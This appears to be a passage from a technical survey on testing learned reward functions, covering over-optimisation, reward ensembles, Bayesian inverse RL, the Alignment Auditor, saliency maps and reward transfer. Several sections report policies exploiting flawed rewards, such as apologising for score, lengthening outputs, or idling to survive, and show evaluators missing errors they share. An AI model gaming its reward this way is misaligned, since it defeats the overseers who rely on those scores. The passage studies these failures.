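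A grid world called "stay inside" illustrates a different cause. A wall with a narrow gap divides the grid into two rooms, and the agent collects reward for staying in the inside room. The sampler stays inside, so the comparisons include little data from the outside room, and a neural network can assign almost any reward to the outside cells. If one of them gets a higher reward than every inside cell, the best policy under the learned reward is to go out and stand on that cell.

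With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. When the reward was the average of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same in both cases, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference.

A hypothetical example shows why averaging helps. Suppose the outside room has 200 cells with a true reward of 0, and the best inside cell has a reward of 10. If the network's errors in the outside cells are independent with a standard deviation of 4, the chance that it scores at least one of them above 10 is 71%. Averaging five independent networks cuts the standard deviation to 1.8 and that chance to nearly zero. But networks trained on the same comparisons share some errors, which averaging can't remove.

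### Over-optimisation

Whether a reward passes also depends on how hard the new policy optimises it. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes how, when a policy trains on a fixed learned reward, the learned score usually keeps rising, while the true reward rises for a while and then often falls. This is called over-optimisation.

McKinney and colleagues describe two early warnings from research on language models. Stiennon and colleagues found in 2020 that a model trained on a learned reward could end up exploiting it. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that their reward model predicted human choices less well among answers it scored highly, which are the answers that training makes more likely.

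Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect in 2023. They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, both to make the comparisons for training smaller reward models and to score the policies optimised for them. They measured optimisation by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when a policy's distribution of answers matches the starting model's and grows as the two diverge. For best-of-N selection, the conventional value is

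KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N,

or 1.8 for the best of 16 answers and 8.0 for the best of 8,192. As Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, summarise the result, the gold reward at first rose with the square root of the divergence, then stalled or fell. Sun and van der Schaar treat the gap between the learned score and the reference score as the degree of over-optimisation. The gap can't reveal errors that both rewards share.

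The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that direct preference optimisation and related methods, which train the policy straight from comparisons, deteriorate in a similar way as the policy moves further from its starting point. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a simple fault in a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, so a policy could raise its score by apologising.

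Aouad and colleagues add the amount of data to the earlier law. In a simplified model, where the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed, they prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. If p is 0.01 and M is 300,000, the logarithm is 8.7, so the gain can't exceed about 4.2σ, and raising K above 8.7 doesn't raise that limit. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it only to 4.7σ.

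They checked the law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-N selection reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest model, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M. But ln M alone explained 99.0%, so the exact form is uncertain for that model. Tests on the larger models favoured the square root of ln M. The experiments covered best-of-N selection and a reweighting of sampled answers, not policy training. The theorem only limits the gain and doesn't predict when the true reward will start to fall.

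### Low error with high regret

Even a large amount of data may not prevent these problems. A learned reward can have a low average error on its training data and still produce a policy with high regret, because optimising a policy changes which situations occur, as *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* warns.

In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) prove that more data of the same kind may not help. They study rewards that are weighted sums of known features, fitted to comparisons by maximum likelihood, the standard method. With more comparisons, the fitted reward converges to the true one on the kinds of pairs in the data. Yet in some problems, the policy that always picks the answer with the highest fitted reward has an expected regret of at least 0.1, however many comparisons there are.

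Suppose answer X has a true reward of 1, and answers Y and Z have a true reward of 0. Of 10,000 comparisons, 9,999 are between X and Y, and one is between X and Z. Z has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, maximum likelihood sets Z's reward as far above X's as the method allows, because no other comparison includes Z, and the policy trained on this reward always answers Z. The expected regret is therefore 0.27. It would be the same with a million comparisons if only one included Z. A held-out test drawn from the same data would hardly ever include Z, so it would find almost nothing wrong.

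Zhu and colleagues' remedy is pessimism, which lowers the scores of answers that are poorly represented in the data. One lucky win is then not enough to rank Z above X. If the data cover good answers well enough, the pessimistic policy's regret shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that a policy trained on a pessimistic reward did well even without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model.

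### Rewards recovered from language models

Retraining can also test a reward that IRL recovers from a language model's outputs. In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) used PPO and a known reward to train two small Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to avoid toxic text. They then tried to recover the reward from the models' behaviour by pairing outputs of the detoxified and original models for the same prompts and treating the detoxified model's outputs as better.

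The recovered reward is a weighted sum of the original model's internal features. If x is the reward of the detoxified output minus that of the original output, the basic max-margin loss is −x when x is positive and −2x when x is negative, so wrongly ordered pairs have more influence on the weights. For example, the loss is −3 when x is 3 and 6 when x is −3.

Joselowitz and colleagues report accuracies of 84.15% for the 70M model's reward and 88.52% for the 410M model's. These figures appear to measure agreement with toxicity labels on test sentences, not with the known reward. The accuracies calculated from the error rates in their appendix are lower, at about 75% and 85%. The 70M model's reward correctly classified 99.2% of the non-toxic sentences but only 50% of the toxic ones, while the 410M model's correctly classified 74.0% of the non-toxic sentences and 95.2% of the toxic ones.

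Agreement with the known reward was weaker, with the 410M reward classifying 72.0% of the test sentences the same way. When they disagreed, each was right about half the time, so they were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. A failed reward that called every sentence non-toxic agreed with the known reward on 64.2%. The method found a usable measure of toxicity, but there is only weak evidence that it found the reward used to train the model.

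Joselowitz and colleagues then trained new models on the recovered rewards. The table gives toxicity probabilities on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of prompts for testing whether models produce toxic text.

| Model | 70M | 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Before detoxification | 12.38% | 23.65% |
| Trained on the known reward | 6.71% ± 0.37 | 22.16% ± 1.16 |
| Trained on a reward recovered from a well-detoxified model | 6.15% ± 1.02 | 22.29% ± 0.55 |
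| Trained on a reward recovered from a poorly detoxified model | 16.51% ± 3.24 | 23.60% ± 0.46 |

The 70M result is convincing because the recovered reward roughly halved toxicity, as the known reward had done. The 410M result is a weak test because even the known reward lowered toxicity by only 1.5 points. The last row shows how much IRL depends on the behaviour it learns from. The original training there had barely changed the model's toxicity, so the paired outputs hardly differed, and training on the 70M reward recovered from them made the new model more toxic than the starting one.

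In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) try to recover better rewards by concentrating on difficult pairs. Their failure-aware IRL counts a pair as a failure if the current reward ranks the two outputs in the wrong order or scores them almost equally. If toxicity labels are available, misclassified outputs also count as failures. The reward is the sum of a base part, trained on all pairs, and a correction, trained only on failures. On failures, the max-margin version requires a wider gap, and the maximum-entropy version a more confident prediction. The algorithm starts with obvious errors and moves on to subtler ones, gradually reducing the extra weight on failures.

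The next table gives results for Pythia-410M. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed toxic texts and false alarms. A lower STARC distance to the known reward is better.

| Method | F1 | STARC distance |
|---|---|---|
| Standard max-margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Standard maximum-entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware max-margin, using labels | 0.749 | 0.669 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, using labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
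| Failure-aware max-margin, without labels | 0.770 | 0.850 |
| Failure-aware maximum-entropy, without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In Patel and colleagues' results, the version without labels classifies toxicity best, but its rewards are further from the known reward, measured by STARC distance, than those of the standard methods. Only the versions that use labels come closer. Patel and colleagues nevertheless write that the version without labels has the lowest STARC distance, which contradicts these results.

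They also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of possible rewards, which reduces ambiguity, but the smaller set may not contain the true reward. The method assumes that the detoxified model's output is always better, although the original model's output will sometimes be less toxic. Requiring a wide gap on those pairs pushes the recovered reward away from the true one, which may explain the large distances.

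The retraining test used a different small model, SmolLM2-360M. Its toxicity rate fell to about 6% with failure-aware IRL, compared with 9% with standard IRL and 4% with the known reward. This is a useful gain, though from a single model. Patel and colleagues give only one retraining figure for failure-aware IRL, so it is unclear whether the rewards closest to the known reward also train the best policies.

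### Bad rewards and bad training

Wen and colleagues object that a badly behaved policy doesn't show whether the reward or the training was at fault. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* shows that a policy can improve very slowly even when the reward ranks its outputs perfectly. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO learn from differences in reward among the policy's own outputs, so they make little progress when the scores are nearly equal. The paper proves that the minimum training time grows in proportion to the variance of these scores raised to the power −1/3. Reducing the variance a thousandfold therefore makes the minimum ten times as long.

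In the paper's main experiment, the researchers trained a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, normalised to the same scale. One was a copy of the true reward that kept its ranking of answers but reduced the separation between them. It was 100% accurate, but it improved the policy more slowly than learned rewards that were 59% to 66% accurate on the model's own answers. For the first couple of passes through the data, one learned reward did better than the true reward. With longer training, the gains from learned rewards levelled off sooner and could reverse, so which reward looks best depends partly on when training stops. It also depends on the starting model, which fits *RewardBench 2*'s finding that a reward model's lineage matters for PPO.

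Wen and colleagues' measure partly addresses the objection, because it compares the policy with one trained on the true reward under the same settings. If the task is too hard for the training method, both policies do worse. But the comparison can't correct for a difficulty that only one of the rewards causes. If the learned reward's scores for different answers are further apart than the true reward's, its policy might gain 3 while the comparison policy gains 2, which would put the learned reward at 150% of the supposed maximum.

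Tracking both the learned score and the true reward during training helps to locate the fault. If the learned score rises while the true reward falls, the learned reward is probably at fault. If neither rises, the policy hasn't optimised the learned reward, and the test provides little evidence about whether that reward ranks behaviour correctly. In "stay inside", McKinney and colleagues avoided this problem by directly computing a near-optimal policy for each learned reward, so poor training can't explain those failures. Their HalfCheetah policies had to learn by exploring, so poor training is harder to rule out there.

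A reward that fails retraining can still be good for scoring fixed systems, because they aren't optimized against it. In "stay inside", a cell outside the room with a wrongly high reward ruins a new policy but doesn't affect a comparison of two existing agents that never leave the room. The accurate reward with small gaps between scores trains a policy slowly but always gives the best answer in a list the highest score. If those gaps are uneven, though, it could still misrank systems by their average scores.

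Passing doesn't guarantee good scoring either, because retraining tests only the new policy's final behaviour. In a simple 10 × 10 grid, McKinney and colleagues found that training the sampler for longer moved the learned reward further from the true one, as measured by EPIC, without clearly harming the relearners. Training on the 70M toxicity reward produced a model about as clean as the original detoxified one, but the reward missed half the toxic test sentences. This was partly because it gave toxic sentences an average score of 1.07, just above its cut-off of zero, and non-toxic ones 11.06. The difference between these scores is enough for training, but flagging toxic sentences also requires a well-placed cut-off.

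A pessimistic reward can work well for training a policy but poorly for scoring other systems. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is common in the comparisons and the other is rare. A pessimistic reward gives the rare answer a lower score. This does no harm in training, because the policy can learn to give the common answer, but a system that already gives the rare answer would be scored too low.

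## Finding the inputs on which a reward cannot be trusted

Pessimism combines the best estimate of an answer's reward and the uncertainty about it into one score. An evaluator who wants to compare systems can instead report the two separately. In the earlier example, answer Z won its only comparison by luck, and maximum likelihood placed it far above answer X. Suppose the evaluator initially believes that the difference between their rewards is 0, give or take 1. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one win changes this to about 0.4, give or take 0.9. The estimate now slightly favours Z, but its margin of error is too large to rank the two.

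### A distribution over rewards

This calculation starts from a prior P(R), which describes how plausible each reward R is before any data arrive, and multiplies it by the probability of the data D under that reward:

P(R | D) ∝ P(D | R) × P(R).

The result is the posterior, a distribution over rewards. Bayesian IRL, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, applies the formula to demonstrations. It usually takes P(D | R) from the Boltzmann-rational model, with β set in advance. The posterior rarely has a simple form, so the algorithm draws samples from it. It proposes a small change to the reward's weights, checks how much better or worse the new reward explains the demonstrations, and accepts or rejects the change accordingly. After many steps, the rewards it has visited are approximately a sample from the posterior.

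The posterior stays wide where the data do not determine the reward. If two rewards predict exactly the same behaviour, as a reward and its shaped copy do, only the prior can make one more probable than the other.

### Bounding the loss of a policy

Brown and Niekum (2017), in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the posterior to put an upper bound on how much return a given policy could be losing. They fix the reward's scale by requiring the absolute values of its weights to add up to 1.

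1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. Under each reward, subtract the policy's expected return from that of the best policy.
3. Sort these losses from smallest to largest.
4. Take the loss at position Nα + 1.645√(Nα(1 − α)) − 0.5, rounded up.

Here α is the share of the posterior that the bound should cover. With 1,000 draws and α = 0.95, the position is 961. The obvious estimate is the 950th loss, and the extra 11 places give 95% confidence that an unlucky set of draws hasn't made the bound too low.

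On 200 random grid worlds, a single demonstration gave an average bound of 0.94, and the bounds held about 98% of the time. An older theoretical bound gave 142.59 from the same demonstration and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to reach 0.94.

Brown and Niekum also scored three driving policies after one demonstration of safe driving. They compared their bound with a worst-case bound, which allows any reward, however badly it explains the demonstration.

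| Policy | Collisions | Posterior bound on loss | Worst-case bound on loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 0.85 | 5.51 |
| Ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.09 | 1.93 |
| Tries to hit other cars | 42.75 | 2.44 | 4.11 |

The worst-case bound ranks the safe driver last because that driver's choice of lanes differs most from the demonstrator's, and some conceivable reward depends only on lanes. The posterior gives such rewards little weight and ranks the three policies correctly.

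The 95% confidence level accounts for random variation in the draws but not for errors in the model of the demonstrator. When the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time, values of β above 1 and up to 10 produced accurate bounds. With β = 50, the algorithm treated the random actions as deliberate, and the bounds were often too low. The formula also treats the draws as independent, although each is made by slightly changing the previous one.

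### Catching policies that do nothing

Bayesian IRL has to solve the task again for every proposed reward, so a single sample would take more than ten hours for an Atari game. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) avoids this by learning from ranked runs, because the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of a ranking without any planning. The method trains a neural network, freezes all but its last layer, and samples only that layer's weights. A laptop can then generate 100,000 samples in about five minutes.

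They learned rewards from 12 mediocre runs per game and scored policies that the data didn't include. One policy in each game did nothing, which in some games lets a player survive for a very long time without scoring. The table compares this do-nothing policy with the most-trained of four partly trained agents and, in Breakout, with an agent trained on the most probable reward. The last column gives the 5th percentile of each policy's return under the posterior, used as a conservative score.

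| Game | Policy | True score | Mean predicted return | 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 2,586.7 | 57.6 | 31.5 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 0 | 102.5 | −1,557.1 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 |
| Breakout | Trained on learned reward | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 |
| Breakout | Idle | 0 | 41.2 | 1.0 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 887.6 | 55.8 | 25.3 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 0 | 2,471.6 | 842.5 |

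In Beam Rider, the mean favours the idle policy, but the cautious score reveals the error. In Seaquest, even the cautious score puts the idle policy far ahead, because almost all the rewards in the posterior assign a high value to survival and nothing in the 12 runs contradicts this. In Breakout, the cautious score ranks the best player last, below one that never releases the ball, because the demonstrators had never played nearly so well. A wide posterior means that a policy is unfamiliar, which can be true of an excellent policy.

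Adding ranked examples fixed both failures. One ranked segment of idle play lowered the idle policy's cautious score in Seaquest to −578.2. In Breakout, ranking one run from each of the two unfamiliar policies raised the good player's score to 289.1 and lowered the idle player's to −13.5. But in Seaquest the uncertainty did not show that the extra segment was needed, so someone had to suspect that doing nothing would score well.

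The posterior also gave a misleadingly high score to a less absurd policy. In 2,000-step runs of Beam Rider, an agent trained on the learned reward got a cautious score of 38.1, against 19.5 for an agent trained on the true reward, but its true score was only 649.4, against 2,135.2. Evaluators should therefore be wary of using a learned reward, even one with a margin of error, to compare a system trained on it with one that wasn't.

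### Uncertain rewards and noisy judges

A reward model may predict a 50% chance that a judge prefers answer x to answer y because the two are equally good and judges split evenly, or because there is too little data to determine which is better. More comparisons help only in the second case. Machine-learning researchers call noise in the judgements aleatoric uncertainty and uncertainty about the reward epistemic uncertainty.

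A posterior over rewards can separate noise in the choice from uncertainty about the reward. Entropy measures how unpredictable a choice is, from 0 for a certain choice to 0.693 for an even one. The entropy of the averaged prediction is the total uncertainty, and the average entropy of the individual predictions is the noise. Subtracting the noise from the total gives the uncertainty about the reward. Suppose half the rewards in the posterior give x a 90% chance of being chosen and the other half give it 10%. The averaged prediction is 50%, with an entropy of 0.693. Each reward's prediction has an entropy of 0.325, so the remaining 0.368 comes from disagreement between rewards. If every reward predicted 50%, the disagreement would be zero, and the evaluator could accept that the answers are about equally good.

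*Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) uses a simpler split. It measures noise by the entropy of one model's prediction, and uncertainty about the reward by the variance across several models. But a single model also predicts 50% when it has learned nothing about a pair, so its entropy includes both noise and uncertainty about the reward.

For large networks, most researchers replace the posterior with an ensemble, which is several reward functions trained from different random starting weights or on different samples of the data. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement within an ensemble shows where the ensemble is wrong. They fine-tuned copies of one language model on human comparisons of summaries, giving each copy a new final layer and a random half of the data. Using disagreement to choose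 which comparisons to label next worked no better than choosing them at random.

To find out why, Gleave and Irving replaced the human judges with a reward model trained on all the data. This gave them the exact probability of every choice, so they knew how much of the uncertainty was noise. The rank correlation between the ensemble's disagreement and its actual error was at most 0.36. Yet the ensemble's average predictions were well calibrated, so good overall calibration doesn't mean that a reward model's uncertainty estimates identify the inputs it gets wrong. Gleave and Irving suspect the ensemble's members were too similar because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

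Some current designs make the ensemble members even more similar. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) trains several small networks on top of one frozen language model and uses their mean, plus or minus a multiple of their standard deviation, as upper and lower limits on the reward. This takes little compute, but the small networks can differ only in how they use the frozen model's features. If those features don't distinguish a true statement from a false one, every network gives the two statements the same score.

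### Errors that the whole ensemble shares

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out what disagreement can measure. Suppose each of J judges has errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. If the judges don't differ in how generous they are overall, then

variance of the average judge's error = σ² (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J),

expected disagreement = σ² (1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J.

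With five judges whose errors are independent and each have variance σ² = 1, the disagreement is 0.8 and the error of their average has a variance of 0.2. If the errors instead have a correlation of 0.8, the disagreement drops to 0.16 and the variance rises to 0.84. The correlated ensemble seems more certain because its judges disagree less, but its average is much less accurate. Adding more equally correlated judges cannot bring the variance below 0.8.

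Analyzing the judges' scores cannot reveal the part of the error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by 2 points, the scores are the same as accurate judges would give if long answers really were 2 points better. Finding the error requires an outside check, such as a program that tests whether an answer is correct. A stronger judge is a poor substitute because its errors look like errors that the ensemble shares. Afrin and Shihab prove that two outside checks with independent errors remove this problem.

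Other results fit this account. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that training on an ensemble of n unbiased rewards approaches the best attainable result at a rate of 1/√n, but notes that shared mistakes remain. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) describes five faults that ensembles failed to prevent because all the members rewarded them. In one case, the policy doubled the length of its outputs. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model learned mathematics from several evaluators' verdicts, but eventually its share of correct answers fell while the evaluators' combined reward kept rising.

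### The Alignment Auditor

*The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025; ICLR 2026) applies the Bayesian approach to rewards recovered from language models. It recovers a distribution over rewards, whereas Joselowitz and colleagues had recovered a single reward from a detoxified model.

As before, the data are paired outputs from an ordinary model and its detoxified version, and the reward is a weighted sum of the language model's internal features, R(o) = θ·φ(o). The features are averaged over the text and held fixed. The weights θ have a Gaussian prior centred on zero, and the Bradley-Terry model gives the probability of each preference. The exact posterior is intractable, so the algorithm fits a Gaussian to it, with a separate mean and variance for each weight and no correlations between weights.

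Bou and colleagues split the pairs into five equal rounds and run 3,000 optimisation steps in each. The posterior from each round becomes the prior for the next. They measure the remaining ambiguity with the log-determinant of the posterior's covariance, which here is the sum of the weights' log variances. Lower values mean a narrower posterior.

The final reward preferred the detoxified output in 75.2% of pairs with Llama-3.2-1B and in 77.3% with the larger Llama-3.1-8B. The experiment was repeated with models trained to be helpful, to see whether the method works beyond toxicity, and the accuracies were 72.5% and 72.9%.

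To show that the rounds remove ambiguity, Bou and colleagues compare them with fitting in one round. The log-determinant was −196 with a single round and −897 with five, while accuracy was 76.0% and 75.2%. They call the difference in log-determinant dramatic, but it is a total over many weights. If the features are the full internal states of Llama-3.2-1B, there are 2,048 of them, and a fall of 701 means that the typical weight's variance shrank by about 29%. A comparison between model sizes is weak for the same reason. The 8-billion-parameter model has a lower log-determinant, −1,285, but its states have 4,096 numbers, so its posterior is wider per weight.

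It's also unclear whether the rounds caused the narrowing. Exact Bayesian updating gives the same posterior whether the data arrive all at once or in five parts, because the probabilities multiply. The appendix doesn't specify whether the single round used all the pairs or only a fifth. If it used a fifth, the comparison shows only that more data narrow a posterior. If it used all of them, exact inference would have produced no difference, so the gap must come from the approximation or from the number of optimisation steps, which may have been 3,000 in one case and 15,000 in the other.

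A more serious problem is that a Gaussian approximation without correlations is most overconfident where two explanations fit equally well, which is the ambiguity the Auditor is supposed to measure. Suppose two features always change together in the pairs, so the data can determine only the sum of their weights. Each weight has a prior variance of 1, and the data fix the sum to within about 0.1. The data contain no information about the difference between the weights, so its variance should stay at 2, but the fitted Gaussian puts it at about 0.02.

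Even an exact posterior can concentrate on a wrong reward function. If the detoxified model also writes blander text, every pair is evidence that blandness is good, and more pairs add to that evidence.

### Does the Auditor's uncertainty find bad inputs?

Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and checked whether the outputs had a higher reward variance under the posterior. An output from a prompt with inserted keywords had a higher variance than one from a clean prompt 86% to 88% of the time. A toxicity classifier's score separated the two only 55% to 58% of the time, and the posterior's mean reward did so 63% to 71% of the time. The variance is therefore useful for detecting unusual inputs.

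They also found a correlation of 0.989 between the reward's variance and an output's distance from the training data, and they take it as confirmation that the model is aware of its own uncertainty. But much of that correlation follows from the formula. When the weights are uncorrelated, the variance of the reward is

Var R(o) = σ₁²φ₁² + σ₂²φ₂² + …,

where σᵢ² is the posterior variance of weight i. Bou and colleagues standardise the features, so each φᵢ measures how far the output is from the training average. Their distance measure also grows with these deviations. If the features were uncorrelated and all the weights had the same variance, the reward's variance would be exactly proportional to the squared distance, whatever the pairs had been. An output with perfectly average features would have no variance at all, even if the reward scored it badly.

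A better test would compare the variance with the reward's actual errors, as Gleave and Irving did. Bou and colleagues could run this test because they use a toxicity classifier as the true reward.

The last stage of the audit is to retrain the original model on the posterior mean. With the first-round posterior, the model learned to avoid toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". With the posteriors from rounds two to five, its outputs were fluent, and toxicity fell about as much as it did with the known reward. This is good evidence that the later rewards work for training, but weaker evidence about the uncertainty estimates, since the retraining used only the mean, and the later means came from more data and more optimisation. The log-determinant fell from round to round, but no particular value marks when a reward becomes safe to use, so it took the retraining to show that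 one round was too few.

### Looking at which inputs change the reward

Uncertainty estimates miss errors that the whole posterior or ensemble shares. An evaluator can sometimes find these errors by examining how the reward function produces its scores. In an early study, *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020), Michaud, Gleave and Russell used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. In simple worlds, they computed the gradient of the reward with respect to each pixel. In Atari games, they blurred one region of the screen at a time and recorded the change in reward.

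One world had a goal block in one of two corners, and the agent earned 1 for covering it. The learned reward predicted this almost perfectly, but the saliency map showed that its output depended little on the picture from before the move, which is needed to tell where the goal had been. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network had learned a shortcut, giving 1 whenever no goal block was visible. They tested this with artificial pictures. The learned reward was close to 1 when there was no goal, close to 0 when there were two goals and the agent covered one of them, and negative when there were many goals.

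In Seaquest, the most important region was the score display, which changes when a player earns points. The network could predict the reward from the display alone.

The maps were much less useful for predicting the consequences. In a world with two goals, the faulty reward gave very different numbers from the true one, yet policies trained on the two did about equally well. Removing the score display made the Seaquest reward noisy, but a policy trained on the noisy version did comparably well. Saliency detects any change in the output, including changes like potential shaping that don't affect the ranking of policies. The shortcut would be disastrous only in a world where the agent could destroy the goal blocks, and an evaluator has to think of that world because the map doesn't show it.

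### Explanations that a person accepts or rejects

In *Verification and Learning Using Explanations*, Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2023) have a person check the explanations. In one example, a self-driving car learns from a driver who always stops for people walking dogs. The data never include a dog alone, so the car might learn to stop for people or dogs, only for people with dogs, or for any object in the road.

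The person picks a situation from the data and asks the car to explain its reward there. The explanation lists how much each feature contributes. If dogs contribute almost nothing, the person rejects the explanation, compares explanations from other rewards that fit the data, and picks the closest one. The algorithm updates the reward and repeats the process. Asking about a familiar situation can therefore expose a fault that would matter only in an unseen one.

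For linear rewards, each choice between two random explanations halves the set of possible rewards on average, so seven choices would eliminate about 99% of them. In five small test domains, the method predicted preferences in new situations better than learning from ranked runs alone. Giving that baseline more runs didn't close the gap. For linear rewards, the baseline's accuracy stopped improving after 128 demonstrations because the additional runs still never showed a dog without a person.

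Saliency maps that show only the size of a gradient correctly identified lava and dogs as important, but did not show whether the reward favoured or penalised them. When the reward is a neural network, an explanation describes it only near the situation being explained, so approval of that explanation is weak evidence about the reward in other situations. Mahmud and colleagues report no trial with human participants, who might approve a plausible list of contributions without noticing what is missing from it.

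### Rewards written as code

*GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) makes the reward readable by expressing it as code. A language model receives states from expert runs and from random behaviour, then writes short Python programs meant to score the expert's states higher. The algorithm keeps the programs that best separate the two groups and gives the language model the states they score wrongly, so that it can revise the programs. In some tasks, the algorithm also trains a policy on the best program and adds that policy's runs to the non-expert examples.

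In BabyAI, a set of grid-world tasks with written instructions, eight expert runs per task were enough to produce reward programs that perfectly separated held-out expert states from negative ones. A policy trained on a single reward for many tasks succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 95% for one trained on the true reward. But separating expert from random behaviour is a weak test of a reward. In a task about opening two doors in a given order, the language model often wrote rewards that ignored the order, because a random agent seldom opens both doors at all. Sapora and colleagues note that a relevant negative example fixes such errors, though a person or a policy has to produce it.

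Reading a reward function's code can reveal faults that no test case has triggered. One published program rewards an agent for setting a phone timer. It searches the user's request for digits and defaults to 60 seconds if it finds none, so an agent asked for "half an hour" would earn full reward for setting a one-minute timer. The program also gives full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the user wants, but anyone reading the code can see that it works this way.

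The published reward for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, is harder to interpret because it refers to the robot's measurements only by number. A reader has to look up that number 5 is forward speed to see that the program rewards moving forward. The comments are also unreliable. One describes a strong bonus when the first measurement is negative, as it supposedly is in expert states, but the line below adds twice that negative value to the reward, which lowers it. With the other terms included, a value of −1 lowers the reward by 2.5 points and a value of +1 lowers it by 2.

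## Using a reward under different dynamics or with a different body

Much of the interest in IRL comes from an old claim, usually credited to Ng and Russell, that the reward is the most succinct and transferable description of a task. In *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024) ask whether a reward learned from one car in one city could be used to train another car in another city.

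If a different driver takes the same car onto the same roads, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) stay the same. A heavier car changes them, because the same pressure on the brake has a different effect. Mathematically, a new body is therefore a change in dynamics, just like ice on the road. A new driver, car or road surface can also lead to states that the source system never reached, such as a skid, for which there are no data.

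### How new dynamics can ruin a reward

S′-redistribution moves reward among the possible next states without changing the average. It is harmless only while the probabilities of those states stay fixed. In the earlier example, the vasopressor worked 90% of the time, and two rewards both valued it at 0.9 and waiting at 0.5. For the vasopressor, the first reward gave 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the second gave 0 for success and 9 for failure.

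Suppose a better drug works 95% of the time, and only the next hour counts. The drug's expected value is now 0.95 under the first reward but only 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 under the second. Waiting is worth more than that under the second reward, so an agent maximizing it would now wait, even though the drug has improved.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this distortion has no limit. Wherever the old and new dynamics differ, whatever average value you choose for each action under the new dynamics, some reward produces it and still fits the old behaviour perfectly. For example, a reward of −200.9 for success and 1,817.1 for failure gives the better drug an average value of −100 under the new dynamics, but still averages 0.9 at the old success rate.

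*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* extends the result to the whole ranking of policies. If the dynamics change even slightly in a single state, two rewards that fit the same behaviour can be as far apart as a STARC metric allows. The paper illustrates this with a slippery grid, where an agent that tries to go right ends up to the right, upper right or lower right with equal probability. A reward of 1 for each outcome has the same average as a reward of −1 for moving right and 2 for each diagonal. When the floor stops being slippery, going right earns 1 under the first reward and −1 under the second.

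Changing the discount factor can cause similar problems, because the shaping terms no longer cancel. The only exception is an environment in which actions never affect the next state. The problem can arise even when the environment stays the same, for instance when an evaluator scores hospitals over a year with a reward inferred from doctors who were thinking about the next few hours.

These are worst cases, and the smaller the change in dynamics, the more extreme the rewards must be to produce them. If all rewards must lie between −10 and 10, raising the drug's success rate from 90% to 95% can shift its average reward by at most 0.05 × 20 = 1. The theorems rule out a guarantee for unrestricted rewards, but they don't imply that a sensible algorithm will usually fail.

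### Learning from experts in two environments

A reward that depends only on the state and action leaves nothing to redistribute. Shaping survives, but it now involves the dynamics:

R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s).

A change of this form does not alter the behaviour of an expert who faces those dynamics, but it may alter the behaviour of an expert who faces others. In *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) show when two such experts are enough to identify the reward. They assume that both experts have the same reward and follow the maximum-entropy model, and that the learner knows their policies exactly. The two policies then determine the reward up to a constant if and only if adding a constant is the only change to the reward that leaves both policies the same.

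To write this in symbols, let T₁ₐ be the table of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state. Let T₂ₐ be the table for the second environment, and I the identity matrix. For each action, form the block

[I − γ₁T₁ₐ, I − γ₂T₂ₐ],

and stack the blocks to make one matrix M. The condition is

rank(M) = 2|S| − 1,

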